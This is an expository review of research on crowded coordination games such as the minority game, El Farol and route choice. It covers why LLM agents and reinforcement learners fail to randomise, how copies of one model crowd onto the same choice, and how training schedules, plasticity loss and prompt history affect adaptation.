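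Newer models have the same difficulty. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, to make choices with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. With reasoning on, the rates at which they chose an option differed from the stated probability by 15 to 19 percentage points on average. When they had a random-number tool, the error fell to 1 to 3 points, about what chance alone would produce.

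Foster also had the models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. In a sample of replies, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for one action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". The tool helps only if a model uses it. Haiku used it in nearly every decision where it was available, but when one prize was larger than the others, Gemma used it in only 7% of decisions.

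When neither action had an advantage, all six models chose the first one listed at least 96% of the time in one of the two roles. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so the overall split was close to even, although the answers to any one prompt hardly varied. This suggests that shuffling the list separately for each copy would help in crowded games. The bias would then split the copies at random, instead of leading them all to the same action as it does when they see the same list.

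Prompts may also help models randomise. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a model writes a random string and then derives its choice from it, which brought capable models' choices close to the stated probabilities. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) reports that stronger models randomised more when told that random play was the equilibrium, while weaker models stayed predictable regardless of the prompt.

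### A stronger model among weaker ones

In a repeated game, copies can also see what happened in earlier rounds and might use it to make different choices. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady tested this with 11 agents who played the minority game for 100 rounds. Some were copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same family. Each agent saw the last three winning sides, its own last three choices and payoffs, and its total score. Winners gained a point and losers lost one. The prompt did not identify the other players' models.

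Chong and colleagues first worked out how many copies of the stronger model could profit from the weaker ones. Suppose that after a certain history, each weaker agent leans towards red and chooses it with probability ½ + ε. Each stronger agent notices this and chooses blue with probability *q*. On average, a weaker agent then adds (½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε to red's lead over blue, and a stronger agent takes away *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1. If stronger agents make up a share *f* of the population, red's expected lead per player is

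2ε(1 − *f*) − (2*q* − 1)*f*

As long as this is positive, blue tends to be the minority side and the stronger agents tend to win. It falls to zero when their share reaches

*f*\* = 2ε / (2ε + 2*q* − 1)

Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 from games with only weaker agents and *q* at 0.737 from games with a single stronger agent. The threshold is therefore 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.474), or 0.14. One stronger agent offsets about six weaker ones, so in a group of 11, one copy (a share of 0.09) should have an advantage, but two copies (0.18) exceed the threshold.

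Past the threshold, if the copies all keep opposing the weaker agents, they overcrowd their own choice and lose. If they could instead split up so that no more of them chose blue than it had room for, they would keep an advantage. The table compares both predictions with the measured advantage, which is the stronger model's average points per round minus the weaker model's. It also includes a third prediction, for copies that share a rule unrelated to what the weaker agents do.

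| Copies of the stronger model | Measured advantage | All oppose the crowd | Shared rule unrelated to the crowd | Copies divide the room on the minority side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.11 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.28 | +0.36 |

The copies lost their advantage when there were two of them, and with six they did much worse than the weaker agents. So the copies did not divide the room among themselves.

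It is less clear whether the stronger model was reading the crowd. Six copies out of 11 that tend to choose alike will usually be the majority on whichever side they pick, so reading the crowd and following an unrelated rule predict nearly the same loss. The predictions differ most for a single copy, where the measured +0.11 favours reading the crowd, but the standard error is 0.13. In a more direct check, the stronger model chose against the weaker agents' lean in 54% of cases, compared with the 60% expected if it was reading the crowd and the 50% expected if it was following an unrelated rule.

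The copies did this damage without always making the same choice. With *q* at 0.737, two copies choose the same side in about 61% of rounds, compared with 50% for two coin-flippers. When all 11 agents were copies of the stronger model, volatility was 2.59 and each agent lost 0.40 points a round. A group made up only of the weaker model did about as well as coin-flippers, with a volatility of 1.00 and a loss of 0.26 points, compared with 0.25 for coin-flippers.

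This pilot used one pair of models, one prompt and one to three runs per combination, and Chong and colleagues analysed only the last 50 rounds of each run. With so little data, the predicted threshold could lie anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25, so its match with the measured threshold of 0.13 only weakly supports the formula. The weaker agents' lean was also barely detectable. The loss with six copies is the firmest result because both runs showed it (−0.25 and −0.41), but two runs are very few.

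### A private random number

If copies lose because they choose alike, giving each one its own source of randomness should help. Chong and colleagues repeated most of the games with one extra line in the prompt, which gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1, hidden from the other players. The agent could use or ignore the number.

The stronger model did not regain its advantage. With one copy, the advantage fell from +0.11 to −0.04. It was close to zero with two copies (−0.04) and three copies (+0.03). With six copies it was −0.24, a smaller loss than before, but this result comes from a single run. The correlation between copies fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two copies and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but hardly changed with three.

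The agents rarely used the number to randomize their choices. An agent could have chosen side A whenever the number was below one half and side B otherwise. The stronger model's choices matched this rule 58% of the time. Choices that ignored the number would match it 50% of the time, so only about one choice in six seems to have followed the rule. The number appeared in 88% of the weaker model's explanations, but its choices matched the rule only 52% of the time.

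Even copies that used the number properly would have to know how often to use it. Suppose each copy replaces its choice with a coin flip in a share *r* of rounds. In a large population, the copies stop outweighing the weaker agents only if *r* is greater than

1 − 2ε(1 − *f*) / ((2*q* − 1)*f*)

Given the pilot's estimates and its shares of stronger agents, that means each copy flips a coin in more than 26% of rounds with two copies, 56% with three and 86% with six. A copy cannot work out the right rate without the number of other copies. With six copies, fewer than one choice in seven would depend on the model's own judgement, so its owner would gain little from having the better model.

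### Overcrowding and assigned personalities

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, also found that more capable models did worse, in 43 runs that included both model agents and random players. Their El Farol games had three or four agents and room for one or two. An agent gained a point for going when there was room or staying away when there was not, and otherwise lost one. With four agents and two places, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overcrowded the bar in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If each agent decided by an independent coin flip, the bar would be overcrowded in 5/16, or 31.25%, of rounds on average.

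This random baseline is a reasonable standard for protecting a power grid from overload, but agents trying to earn points would go more often than it assumes. If the other three agents toss coins, going wins in four of eight cases and staying away wins in only one. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium of this game, each agent goes about 65% of the time and overcrowding occurs in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore behaved much like independent, payoff-seeking players, and only the larger models clearly went too often.

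The gap between larger and smaller models is also uncertain. The runs varied in the number of agents, the number of places, the agents' assigned personalities and the method of adding randomness. In some runs, the added randomness reversed 15% of final choices. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences could explain part of the gap, and they report no margins of error for it.

The personalities assigned to the agents had large effects. There were six, five of which added a sentence or two to the prompt. In groups of three larger models with one place at the bar, agents described as cautious and preferring to stay home when in doubt overcrowded it in 25% of rounds. The figure was 70% for contrarians, 81% for agents who believed that attendance patterns repeat, and 89% for optimists. The optimists' prompt said that they expected the bar not to be too crowded, so this result may be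 due more to the prompt than to the model.

In these groups, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. The optimists overcrowded the bar because each of them went too often. They did not switch at the same time, so breaking up synchronised moves would not have helped them.

Mori and Johnson also sorted 154 agents into three behavioural types. "Opportunistic" agents (48%) went to the bar in 85% of rounds on average, "Aggressive" agents (27%) in 59%, and "Conservative" agents (25%) in 20%. The sorting method produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, so it does not show that three types naturally exist. The types also partly reflect the prompts. About three-quarters of both the optimists and the agents who believed that patterns repeat were Opportunistic, and 58% of the cautious agents were Conservative. Agents with the same personality description often ended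 up in different groups, so personality does not explain everything, but unlike the Q-learners, these agents did not start out identical.

Two of the figures also cannot describe the same runs. Overcrowding required at least three of the four agents, so if it occurred in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must have contributed to it in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson classify 19 of the 20 agents in their four-agent experiments with larger models as Aggressive, a type that contributed to overcrowding in only 21% of rounds on average.

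### Copies that talk to one another

Copies of one model can become different without being assigned personalities. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 copies of GPT-4o at random points on a grid with a bar in the middle. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay put, send a message to agents nearby, and write itself a short note for the next step. The prompt set no goal. Only agents in the bar learned whether it was crowded (12 or more agents inside).

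In all ten runs, the number of agents in the bar rose to the threshold and then tended to settle slightly above it. Agents in the bar stayed 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% of the time when it was crowded. Agents who remained after the bar first became crowded had usually been there longer than those who left. In one run, an agent repeatedly left to make room for others.

All 20 agents began with the same model and no memories, so their different behaviour must have come from their starting positions, their conversations and chance. Because the agents had separate positions, notes and conversations, the runs can't show which mattered most. The agents had an easier task than drivers who must all choose at once. An agent took many steps to reach the bar, so attendance changed gradually and agents could respond before everyone had arrived. This resembles the one-at-a-time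 switching that leads drivers to an equilibrium.

### Would a mixture of models spread out?

In the naming experiment, when agents had to avoid matching each other, different models made the same choice much less often than copies of one model did, so mixing models should reduce crowding.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, are less optimistic about mixing models. They asked seven models how they would trade in 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that could be explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how closely the models agreed on the rest. Pairs of models with higher scores on general ability tests agreed more closely. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

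If σ² is the variance of the remaining part of one model's trades and ρ is the average correlation between models, the average over *N* models has a variance of

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so even a very large mixture of such models would remove only about half the variance.

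These results are compatible with the naming experiment. Ross and colleagues compared different models with one another but not with copies of themselves, so a mixture of models could still be better than a population of copies. The link with ability is less certain than their statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models. Their scenarios also varied price trends and analysts' views, so some of the agreement may come from models responding sensibly to the same information.

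Agreement can be useful in a market. In a simulation by Ross and colleagues, traders running the same model shared a market with others who traded at random. The more model traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Agreement helped because everyone could be right about which way the price should move, whereas in the minority game the majority is always wrong.

Agreement became harmful when the traders received the same false information. In some runs, every model trader read eight comments each round saying that the asset was worth 25–30% less than it appeared to be. In those runs, markets with only model traders had an average pricing error five to seven times as large as markets with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. A message that every agent saw moved most of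 them the wrong way, as the warning did in Ezaki and colleagues' two-road game.

### Telling the explanations apart

Copies may crowd onto the same option because they share a rule that ignores the other players, such as choosing the first option on a list. They may instead all judge the crowd correctly but respond in the same way, without accounting for each other's responses. Or they may recognise that they should randomise but be unable to do it.

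An inability to randomise does not fully explain why copies make the same choice. In the two-player games of Sinishaw and colleagues, models wrote down a probability for each action, and the researchers calculated payoffs directly from these numbers. A model could have written 50% for each of two actions without having to pick one at random, but several favoured the same action as their copies. Ballestero and colleagues also found that models could vary their answers more than they usually did. Copies agreed 26% of the time when they had to differ but could choose their own method, and 12% when the same models were told to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random.

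It is harder to tell whether copies of a model choose alike because they follow the same rule or because they read the crowd the same way. GPT-5.4 mini avoided the road named in the warning whatever the mix of people and agents around it, which suggests a shared rule. The pilot results for Gemini 3.1 Pro fit either explanation.

A two-stage experiment could separate all three explanations. In the first stage, one copy would play the minority game against 100 programmed players who lean towards red after some histories and towards blue after others. The prompt would show enough past rounds to reveal these leanings. Halfway through, the experimenters would reverse all of the leanings. A copy that follows a rule unrelated to the crowd would keep choosing as before, while one that bases its choices on the crowd's leanings would reverse them once the new results filled its prompt.

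In the second stage, copies would replace half of the programmed players, and the prompt would give the number of copies. Each copy would state a probability of choosing red, much as the students did with their urns in *The Minority of Three-Game*. In some rounds the copy would choose for itself, and in others a computer would draw the choice using the stated probability. If the crowding disappeared only when the computer drew, the copies had chosen a suitable probability but could not follow it. If they all stated a 90% chance of blue, the computer's draw would hardly reduce the crowding, because they had chosen the wrong probability.

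Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A random-number tool helps if the copies' reasoning calls for a random choice, and shuffling the options helps if the copies tend to pick the first one. If the copies all assess the crowd correctly, each needs a count of how many others are doing the same, but that count may not be available in an open market.

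## What makes a machine learner stop adapting?

Unlike a person who drives the same way to work out of habit, a machine learner may be unable to try an alternative. Its designer may have ended its exploration or training, its neural network may no longer learn well, or its prompt may leave out what has changed. None of these causes depends on whether the crowd's behaviour has settled. Routing experiments show that the prompt matters, and traffic simulations show that ending training can lock in a poor choice. We still have to infer from other evidence how fading exploration and networks' declining ability to learn affect crowded games.

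### Exploration that runs out

A Q-learner can learn about a road only by taking it. Designers often make it explore at random frequently at first and then less and less, so that it ends up using what it has learned. In a crowded game, traffic may change after the learner has stopped exploring, and it can't detect changes on roads it no longer takes.

Suppose a learner updates its estimates as Ezaki and colleagues' baseline learner does. It starts with an estimate of 60 minutes for each road, and after each trip it moves its estimate for the road it took three-tenths of the way towards the actual journey time. On day 1 it takes the south road with all 49 other drivers. The trip takes 100 minutes, so its estimate for that road rises to 72. From day 2 the traffic is steady. The learner and 29 others take the north road in 68 minutes, while 20 drivers take the south road in 52. The learner's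 estimate for the north road climbs towards 68 but never reaches its estimate of 72 for the south road, so it keeps taking the north road, although the south road would take it only 53.6 minutes.

A single random trip south would lower that estimate to about 66.5, and the learner would soon change roads permanently. But if the chance of a random choice starts at 20% on day 1 and shrinks by a tenth of its value each day, with random choices split evenly between the roads, the learner has a 40% chance of never taking the south road again. If it has not taken that road again by day 20, the chance that it never will is 89%. If the chance of a random choice stayed at 20%, the learner would almost certainly take the south road within 50 days.

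People have no such schedule, and they can hear about the other road from a colleague. The studies of Q-learners by Zhang and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues show that the amount of exploration affects whether a population settles, but both kept that amount constant during each run, so the claim that a schedule would freeze a population is an inference. A schedule could also help by preserving an even split that late random moves would disturb, but it does harm when the split it preserves is uneven.

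### Training that ends

Designers commonly train a neural network first and then use it with its weights fixed. The network then follows a fixed rule, though it may still act differently when its inputs change. For example, a self-routing car that receives the number of earlier cars on each road can still respond to that number after training, but it cannot learn that the same number has come to mean something different.

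*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates self-driving cars that learn their routes among human drivers. It begins with 22 simulated people choosing between two roads. Where the roads meet, drivers on the shorter one must give way to those on the longer one. Everyone taking the short road is one equilibrium, in which nobody has to give way and journeys average 53.1 seconds. Everyone taking the long road is another, even though journeys average 65.9 seconds, because a driver who switched to the short road would have to wait for all the others.

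This route-choice game shows how hard learning becomes when several machines learn at once, although it is not a crowded game, because drivers do best on the same road as everyone else. After 200 days, ten of the 22 drivers became self-routing cars, while the other 12 kept to their routes. A single self-routing car quickly found the better road with every algorithm tested. With ten such cars, five of the seven algorithms, including independent Q-learning, still had not settled after about 8,000 days, or 22 years. The other two, both versions of proximal policy optimisation, needed about 1,000 days when everyone had started on the long road and about 6,000 when everyone had started on the short one. Some algorithms had trouble with as few as three to five self-routing cars.

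When everyone had started on the short road, much of the delay fell on the human drivers. Their journeys averaged 67.9 seconds with Q-learning cars and 51.2 with cars using MAPPO, one of the two algorithms that settled. Over roughly 8,100 days, each human driver lost an average of about 34 hours with Q-learning cars and 12 with MAPPO cars. When everyone had started on the long road, the delay fell on the cars, because any car that left it had to give way. Q-learning cars averaged 80 seconds and MAPPO cars 69.9, while the human drivers gained slightly.

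These learners kept changing for too long, but ending their training does not solve the problem. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) used a similar network and had the cars spend the last 100 days applying what they had learned, without exploring. Cars that had trained with deep Q-learning to shorten only their own journeys averaged 64.1 seconds, and the human drivers averaged 70.3. When the training also penalised each car for delaying the other cars, the averages fell to 56.8 seconds for the cars and 50.9 for the human drivers.

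Psarou and colleagues checked all 1,024 combinations of the ten cars' choices and found only one equilibrium, in which every car takes the short road. On any day when the selfish cars chose another combination, at least one of them could have saved time by switching roads on its own. This is the clearest example of machines that stopped adapting before reaching an equilibrium, although this game, too, rewards drivers for making the same choice.

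Ordinary congestion played a larger part in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 1,035 drivers in the German city of Ingolstadt, each with four possible routes. After 300 days, 40% of the drivers switched to self-routing cars, which trained for 10,000 days and then drove for 100 days with their policies fixed. In that final period, the cars' journeys were 3.7% shorter than those of the human drivers they had replaced, but the remaining human drivers' journeys were 1.7% longer.

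Training the cars with a small penalty for delaying others reduced the human loss to 1.1% and left the cars no worse off. But when only the tenth of cars that affected traffic most were trained this way, their own journeys became 0.2% longer, while the selfish cars gained 4.2%. An owner therefore has little reason to choose the considerate setting alone.

The simulated people also stopped learning once the cars arrived, so they could not avoid the streets the cars had crowded. Real drivers might lose less, since people who shared roads with language-model agents found the road the agents left empty. But adaptation does not always help. In the first simulation by Psarou and colleagues, when human drivers could also change roads, the cars that had settled on the short road ended up on the slower one, and everyone's journeys lengthened. Neither city study changed the traffic after training,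 so the results do not show how well a car with fixed weights would cope with different traffic.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A neural network can gradually lose its ability to learn new things even while it keeps training, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and co-authors demonstrated it in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) with networks that learned thousands of image-recognition tasks in turn. In 2024 they published further experiments, including one with a simulated ant-like robot that walked on ground with changing friction. According to *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the robot at first adjusted its gait to these changes, but adapted less well after long training.

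The precise cause remains unknown (*AltNet*, 2025). Some units in a network become inactive, and others develop weights so large that each update barely changes them. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated movement tasks and found that it could speed up plasticity loss in harder tasks but preserve plasticity in easier ones. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training. Rewards in a crowded game are also noisy, because other players keep changing their choices, but it is unclear whether this noise would have the same effect.

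The problem also affects groups of agents that learn together. In *Stagnant Neuron* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), two cooperating agents learned five payoff tables in turn and then returned to the first. Their error levelled off well above where it had been the first time. In a team combat game, agents that had trained on several tasks did worse on one they had once mastered than a new network with the same amount of training.

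Liu and colleagues traced the failure to adapt partly to units whose updates, relative to the size of their weights, were less than a quarter of the average for their layer. When they created such units artificially, the error rose, which suggests that such units help cause the problem.

*MEAL* (2025) reports a much smaller loss in a different set of multi-agent tasks, over more than ten billion steps of training. Its network had a separate output for each task, which may have protected it. A routing program would be harder to protect this way because changes in traffic don't come labeled. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation*, a 2026 paper on drone networks, warns that agents learning together may also overfit to early coordination patterns. On two roads, cars could keep to an early split after it stops working.

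None of these experiments used a crowded game, so loss of plasticity is only an inferred cause there. It also cannot explain why the Q-learners of Zheng and colleagues settled, because those agents stored their values in a table, where each update corrects a value by the same fraction of the error however long the agent has been learning. A direct test would train cars controlled by neural networks through many changes in traffic, return them to the first traffic pattern, and compare them with new cars given equal training. If the new cars did better, the old ones would have lost plasticity.

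### What the prompt shows

A language-model agent can adapt only to what is in its prompt, so Goodyear and colleagues tested how much the presentation of past rounds matters. In their routing game, which matched a 2009 experiment with 18 people, GPT-4o agents saw one of eight versions of the history. The versions combined three choices:

- a full transcript, including the agent's earlier replies, or a summary of each round
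- the agent's past payoffs or its regrets, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route
- the agent's own past routes only, or also the number of drivers on every route

The two routes were equally good when each carried nine of the 18 agents. With full transcripts, the quieter route carried only about 15% of the agents, or roughly three. With summaries, it carried about 40%, or seven. If the agents had chosen by coin toss, the quieter route would also have averaged just over 40%, so the split with summaries was about what chance would produce. But the agents that saw summaries of their own routes and regrets changed routes far less often than two standard learning algorithms did in the same game.

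Averages over all 40 rounds hide these differences. Large swings in opposite directions cancelled out, so agents given transcripts averaged close to nine drivers per route, as people did. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that the transcripts led agents to react mainly to the previous round, but they base this on an informal reading of the agents' replies.

Agents also changed routes less when they could not see what the others had done. When they could see this, they sometimes predicted that others would switch to a route and then took it anyway. People in Bottazzi and Devetag's minority games instead repeated their choices more when they could see more. The comparison is imperfect because those people saw each player's choice, while the agents saw only totals.

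Regrets made a clearer difference in a second game with an extra route that was always at least as good as the other two. An average of 4.7 agents took it when given transcripts, payoffs and everyone's choices, compared with 17.7 when given summaries, regrets and only their own choices. In the original experiment, an average of 14.8 people took it. Settling on the extra route is the right choice in this game, whereas no route is always best in the two-route game.

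In *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, Liu, Yang and Yin (2025) found much steadier play among 40 agents who chose between two unequal roads each day for 20 days. The first road took 20 minutes plus 3 for every driver on it, and the second took 40 minutes plus 1 for every driver. On day 1, all 40 agents chose the first road and needed 140 minutes. After six days of adjustment, 15 were on the first road and 25 on the second, and both roads took 65 minutes. This split was a pure equilibrium, since an agent who switched alone would have needed 68 minutes on the first road or 66 on the second, and it stayed stable.

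The agents saw only their own past journeys, but their prompt also encouraged inertia, a reluctance to change without good reason. In a companion simulation about when to leave for work, agents converged more slowly or not at all without that instruction. Liu and colleagues did not report the same test for route choice, so the instruction may also explain why the route-choice agents settled. Closing a lane on day 10 would have shown whether they could still adapt.

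The studies presented history in very different ways:

| Study | History in the prompt | Traffic numbers shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodyear and colleagues, transcripts | Every round, with the agent's replies | In half of the versions | About 3 of 18 agents on the quieter route |
| Goodyear and colleagues, summaries | Every round, as a list | In half of the versions | About 7 of 18 agents on the quieter route |
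| Liu and colleagues | Own recent journeys and a general impression of older ones | No | Equal journey times after six days |
| Ezaki and colleagues, no traffic report | Own last five journeys | No | Nearly all agents on one road, switching every day |

In the last two rows, the agents had similar information but behaved in opposite ways. The instruction to favour staying put is an obvious difference, although the roads and other parts of the prompts also differed. In the runs where agents froze under a warning, a longer history did not get them moving again. The prompt's wording about the history can therefore matter as much as the history's length.

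A formula outside the prompt can also make language-model agents settle. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025), one model represented each group of similar travellers. Every day the model identified the routes that had worked well, and a formula raised the probability of taking them by a step that shrank over time. Traffic came close to equilibrium on three road networks. When the model controlled the whole update, traffic kept fluctuating. The shrinking steps seem to have caused much of the settling, though the model's judgements helped determine where traffic settled.

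### Fitting agents to people who keep changing

The simulations of self-routing cars assume that human drivers have settled after 200 or 300 days, but people in a shorter experiment were still changing their habits in its second half. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used data from 15 people who chose routes for 160 rounds. Nine chose between an expressway and one local road, and six chose between the same expressway and another local road. The expressway took about 16 minutes with seven drivers on it and 24 with eight.

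Liu and colleagues tried to reproduce each person's choices with a GPT-4o agent. The agent had a memory of recent rounds and a written persona describing how the person seemed to decide. During the first 80 rounds, a second model compared the agent's choices with the person's and rewrote the persona. The researchers then tested the agent on the last 80 rounds, with the person's actual history in its memory.

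The agents predicted 65.5% of choices correctly, compared with 54.9% for agents with a memory but no persona. But a simpler method, guessing that each person would always take the road they had favoured in the first half, would have been right about 62% of the time, based on the shares that Liu and colleagues report.

That guess often fails because people changed their habits. Liu and colleagues name six people who did so substantially, but by their figures, eight of the 15 changed their use of the local road by more than 18 percentage points. (They label the two periods as 20 days each, but shares such as 1.3% fit periods of 80 rounds.) If a person chose independently each round with fixed odds, the difference between the two periods would have a standard deviation of at most 8 points.

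These changes hardly affected the total number of drivers on the expressway, which averaged 6.7 in the first half and 6.4 in the second. The group also didn't sort itself into fixed roles. Only two people took the same road at least 90% of the time in the first half, and three did in the second. One of the first two took the local road in 90% of the first 80 rounds but only 40% of the last 80, after the agent's persona had stopped changing.
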